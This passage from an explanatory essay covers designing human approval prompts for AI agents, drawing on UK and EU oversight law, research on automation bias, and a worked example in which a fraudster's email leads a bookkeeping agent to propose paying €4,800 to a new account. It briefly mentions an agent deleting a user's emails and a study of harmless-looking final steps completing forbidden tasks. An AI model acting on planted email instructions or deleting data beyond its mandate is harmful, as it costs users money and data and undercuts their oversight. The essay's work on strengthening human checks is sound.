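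These duties don't apply yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

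### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". If such a decision also has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell that person, who can then give their side, contest the decision and have a human review it.

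These provisions took effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes them as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

The law doesn't generally require a person to review each decision in advance, but its safeguards for automated decisions apply only when no person was meaningfully involved. Suppose a lender's AI agent recommends refusing a loan, and an employee clicks Approve without reading the file. If the lender wrongly counts that click as meaningful involvement, the applicant loses the safeguards she would have had if no human had taken part.

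The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tries to prevent this in draft guidance that it published for consultation in March 2026. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) states that involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision while it can still change
- have the authority to alter it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic and risks
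- take into account the data behind it.

This applies to every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. The organisation should also keep a record of how the person was involved.

The last item on the list comes closest to requiring care, but it's the hardest to verify. A log can record that an employee opened the file and clicked Approve four minutes later, but not whether she spent those four minutes thinking about the applicant or answering an email.

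The ICO has started to apply these ideas to agents, and in October 2026 it asked for evidence on how organisations manage them. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects organisations to judge the whole workflow, because human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions isn't necessarily meaningful. Hossain and colleagues studied a similar problem, in which a harmless-looking last step completes a forbidden task. The ICO accepts that extra prompts and approval steps add friction, but suggests they may be necessary.

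### Approvals outside both sets of rules

The bookkeeper's payment to a paper supplier almost certainly falls outside both, because it is neither a high-risk use under the AI Act nor a significant decision about a person. The same is true of a developer's approval of a shell command and of Summer Yue's agent deleting her emails.

Whether the rules apply depends more on the action than on the software. If the same agent proposed rejecting a job applicant, both sets of rules could apply. The ICO's examples of decisions that can be significant include setting a factory worker's pay for each shift and freezing a bank account.

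Other laws still apply to ordinary approvals. For instance, the bookkeeper's emails contain personal data, and the ICO expects approval thresholds to be proportionate to what an agent can do with such data. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) advises consumers to check when an agent needs approval and notes that they can start with its most limited mode. This advice doesn't oblige companies to make that mode the default. The ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027.

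### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules of this kind can make matters worse. He says the vast majority of research shows that people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases, so a rule that relies on them to do so creates a false sense of security. Officials adopt a flawed system because they expect a human to check it, and the people who sold or chose the system face less blame when it causes harm.

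Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify doing so and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts much of this criticism. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says that just adding a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes. It cites a Polish system that sorted job seekers into categories. Advisers could override the system, but they had too much work and too little guidance, and some managers discouraged overrides. It also cites an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending were no more likely to follow an AI's fair recommendations than its unfair ones.

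But the EDPS doesn't conclude that oversight is hopeless. It adopts four conditions from earlier research: reviewers need a way to intervene, the relevant information, real authority to disagree, and intentions that fit the role. It also wants regular audits. In Spain, an audit found that police followed an algorithm's assessment of domestic violence risk in 95% of cases, and the EDPS treats this as a reason to ask whether officers were exercising their own judgement. (As with approval rates, the figure alone can't settle that.)

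The four conditions are necessary, but perhaps not sufficient. The trader at Citigroup could have cancelled the $444 billion order, had the total on the screen, and presumably didn't want to lose the firm's money. Green's demand for evidence is therefore still justified after the EDPS's reply, and the EDPS has since moved towards it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, includes measuring the rate at which reviewers detect errors. It also warns that a system which often needs human correction isn't ready for use.

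### Eight principles

The table lists eight principles for designing approvals. "Inferred" means that the principle is based on evidence from another setting and has not been tested directly on AI approvals.

| Principle | Main cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ask rarely, according to the possible loss and whether anyone can undo it | Some small harms go through | Inferred from warnings and a cost calculation |
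| Show the exact action and its consequence | Slower reading and more refusals | One small experiment on agent approvals |
| Make checking cheap | Software must find the right evidence | Inferred, partly from a study of misleading agents |
| Preselect nothing, and let silence mean no | Work stops until someone answers | Inferred from cookie banners |
| Choose the moment | Delay | Inferred from security warnings |
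| Send long or irreversible decisions to a larger screen | Delay for people away from a computer | Inferred from mixed evidence |
| Allow delay and undo | Slower work, and perhaps less careful approvals | Inferred, with no experiment behind it |
| Test reviewers with harmless planted cases | Staff time and goodwill | Inferred, mainly from airport screening |

### When to ask

Each prompt takes time and may weaken the response to the next one, so an agent should ask only when reading is worth its cost. The loss to count is the part that nobody can reverse:

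expected loss = chance of harm × value at stake × chance that nobody can undo it

Suppose an agent proposes deleting a design file worth €4,000, and 1 in 1,000 such deletions is a mistake. The expected loss from a permanent deletion is €4. If the agent instead moves the file to a recycle bin from which staff can recover it 95% of the time, the expected loss is €0.20. That is too little to justify thirty seconds of a person's time, so an automated check can handle actions like this.

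The software should limit the total an agent can spend over a day or a job, as well as the amount of each action. Otherwise, an agent that may spend €500 at a time without asking could make ten payments of €450.

One result counts against this principle. In Yan's experiment, people who saw prompts only for flagged actions approved a slightly larger share of overreaching actions than people who answered every prompt. A single simulated day may be too short for fatigue to set in, but the result suggests that people don't automatically give prompts more attention when they see fewer of them.

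The timing of a prompt also matters because people handle interruptions badly. The EDPS checklist suggests giving reviewers no other tasks during a review and limiting each reviewer's workload per shift. A small firm can't employ a full-time reviewer, but its bookkeeper could set aside ten minutes at 11:00 and 16:00 to review payments that can wait, though this carries some risk of habituation.

### What to show, and on which device

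Like Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen, the approval prompt should take the amount, recipient or command from a record of the real action, not from the agent's description of it. It should also state what the action will change, such as "This deletes 1,204 emails permanently".

A clear explanation can also mislead. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with help from an algorithm. When its recommendation was wrong but came with an easily understood explanation, their choices became significantly less accurate. An approval prompt should therefore separate facts that the software has verified from reasons that the agent has supplied.

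For the same reason, confidence scores are a doubtful addition. The EDPS recommends them for judging how reliable an output is, and they could help if they have proved accurate in the past. But an agent that misread a forged invoice might still report high confidence, and "98% certain" beside the Allow button would act as a recommendation to approve.

Interfaces can make checking quick and easy by putting the evidence that would expose a mistake next to the decision. For a payment, that is the account number the firm used last time. For a deletion, it could be the five most recent files on the list, because recent files would show that an agent meant to delete old ones had made a mistake. Somebody has to choose these comparisons in advance, and reviewers may stop looking for problems that the comparisons don't cover.

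The evidence that a larger screen helps is mixed. Some experiments have found that people understand less on a phone and others have not, and German investors who bought riskier assets on their phones also did so on tablets. A stronger reason to approve actions at a desk is that a bookkeeper, for example, can phone the supplier while looking at both the request and last year's invoice.

Designers can restrict approval more than refusal. For example, a phone could let people refuse any action or stop the agent, but not approve a long command or an irreversible payment. Wrongly refusing a bill usually delays payment by a day, while wrongly paying one can lose the whole amount. Some people would open a laptop and approve without reading, so a larger screen makes a proper check possible but doesn't ensure one.

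### Defaults, silence and second thoughts

An approval prompt should not preselect either button, so that a stray press of Enter doesn't answer it. "Always allow" should have more protection than "Allow" because it also applies to every later case. It could go on a settings page instead of beside "Allow".

If nobody replies to an approval prompt, the agent shouldn't act. But it may then sit idle all night over a trivial question, which encourages people to turn off the prompts. Doing nothing can also cause harm, for example when an insurance policy is about to lapse. In such cases, the prompt should give the deadline and the consequence of missing it.

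A delay before the action takes effect gives people a chance to reconsider or learn something new. The approval screen could state that a payment will leave the bank at 10:00 the next day and offer a Cancel button until then. But waiting doesn't reveal an error unless somebody looks again at different evidence. Citibank found its mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders the next day, yet a one-day hold might not have stopped it, because staff may have noticed the error only after the money had gone.

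Undo has a similar weakness. People who know they can reverse a decision may take less care over it and then never revisit it. Nobody appears to have tested whether this cancels out the benefit of undo when people approve an agent's actions.

### Committing to a judgement first

Automation bias may be weaker if people make up their own minds before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea and two related ones on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong.

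Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to make an initial choice first, wait before the suggestion appeared, or ask to see it. The researchers call these three designs *cognitive forcing*. Taken together, they made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than showing an explanation straight away did. Because this result combines all three designs, it's weaker evidence that making an initial choice helps on its own.

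People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more on average than people who don't, so a firm that relied on these designs might give the least help to those who need it most.

A later experiment suggests that judging first can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. This looks more like a shifted criterion (less willingness to agree) than a higher d′ (a better ability to tell right advice from wrong).

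The EDPS suggests that auditors examine whether reviewers do better when they form their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and that organisations use this method to detect automation bias in work that isn't urgent.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer is hard to apply to agent approvals, because people usually learn that there is a decision to make from the agent's proposal. A bookkeeper can't decide whether to pay a bill she hasn't heard of. She could, however, use her own records to enter the amount and account she expects before the software shows what the agent filled in. This suggestion is an inference from studies that used tasks about food and X-rays.

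### Planted test cases

A firm can estimate its reviewers' detection rate by adding harmful-looking proposals that do nothing if someone approves them. Airports do something similar with *threat image projection*, in which software inserts pictures of weapons or other threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether she caught each one. The EDPS suggests the same approach for people who oversee automated decisions, and suggests recording how accurately and quickly they respond.

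To test the bookkeeper, the firm might copy a genuine invoice and change the account number. If she approves it, the software discards the payment and shows her what she missed. Her legitimate approval rate is the share of invoices she approves among those the firm later confirms were genuine.

Measuring one person's detection rate precisely takes a long time. If she gets one test a month and catches 9 out of 12 in a year, her rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 43% to 95%. A team of 20 with the same average would produce 240 results in a year, which would narrow the interval to roughly 70% to 80% if the results were independent. The tests are therefore more useful for evaluating a prompt's design, or a whole department, than for ranking employees.

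Planted cases also make harmful proposals more common, which may keep people alert, as brief bursts of frequent targets did in the visual-search experiments. If so, the measured detection rate will overstate how often reviewers would catch harmful proposals after the firm stops testing. The rate will also be too high if the planted cases are cruder than real fraud. A reviewer who catches a real fraud might mistake it for a test and not report it, so the software should promptly show her which it was.

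Staff may resent being tricked with planted cases, particularly if missing one affects their pay. The EDPS recommends responding to failures by reviewing the whole system instead of looking for someone to blame. If most reviewers miss the same planted case, the design of the screen is more likely to be at fault than the reviewers.

### An agent proposes paying €4,800 to a new account

Suppose the bookkeeper works for a firm in the eurozone. The firm's agent pays small bills to known accounts without asking. It reads an email from a fraudster posing as a supplier, Northside Paper, with an invoice for €4,800 and a note that the supplier has changed banks.

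A poor prompt reaches her phone at 18:50, while she is on the train:

```text
Your assistant needs you!
Pay the Northside Paper invoice?
All details checked.

[x] Always allow this supplier

        [  ALLOW  ]        not now
```

The amount and the new account are missing, and "All details checked" is the agent's own claim. One tap would pay the fraudster and approve whatever he sends next.

A better phone prompt arrives at 9:00 the next morning:

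```text
Payment request: €4,800 to Northside Paper

This would go to a NEW account, not the one you have paid 12 times since 2024. The new account number came from an email.

If you do nothing, no money is sent.
The invoice is due in 9 days.

[ Refuse ]      [ Review on computer ]
```

She can refuse on the phone but can't approve. The due date tells her that she has time to wait.

At her desk, she sees this:

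```text
PAYMENT REQUEST                    Not yet approved

Amount         €4,800.00
Payee          Northside Paper
Last paid to   Account ending 4417, in September
Now paying to  New account (number hidden for now)

Verified       Invoice total matches the order
Not verified   That the supplier has changed banks

Documents      [September invoice]   [New email]

1. Phone Northside Paper. Use the number on the
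   September invoice, not the one in the email.
2. Type the last four digits of their account: [    ]

If the digits match, you can approve. The money then
leaves at 10:00 tomorrow, and you can cancel until then.

[ Refuse ]      [ Hold ]      [ Approve: locked ]
```

The table matches each change to the principle behind it.

| Change from the poor prompt | Principle |
|---|---|
| The agent pays small, familiar bills without asking | Ask rarely |
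| The prompt states the amount, the new account and what hasn't been verified | Show the exact action and its consequence |
| The old account, the September invoice and the new email are on one screen | Make checking cheap |
| The ticked box has gone, and no answer means no payment | Preselect nothing, and let silence mean no |
| The request waits until 9:00 | Choose the moment |
| She can approve only on the computer | Send irreversible decisions to a larger screen |
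| The payment leaves the next day, with a Cancel button until then | Allow delay and undo |

The four-digit field makes her enter the digits the supplier tells her before she sees what the agent has filled in, so she has to make her own judgement first. The screen then shows the full number. After that, the bank's own app displays the amount and payee again and ties her approval to them.

She phones the supplier, whose accounts clerk says the firm hasn't changed banks and reads out a number ending in 4417. The digits don't match the agent's, so the Approve button stays locked. She refuses the payment and reports the email.

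The call takes five minutes, or €5 of her time at €60 an hour. If it raises the chance of catching a fraud by 50 percentage points, it pays for itself when more than about 1 in 480 such requests is fraudulent:

€5 ÷ (€4,800 × 0.5) ≈ 0.0021

Ordinary bills might not reach that rate, but emailed changes of bank account could easily exceed it, because they are a well-known method of fraud. So the agent should ask about the new account, even though it pays familiar bills by itself.

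The design still has two weaknesses. She could copy the four digits from the email instead of calling, although she would have to deliberately ignore an instruction. And if Northside Paper really had changed banks but had billed for paper that never arrived, the digits would match and the payment would go through. The firm could test for both by showing its planted cases on the same screen, some with a false account number and some billing for goods that nobody received.
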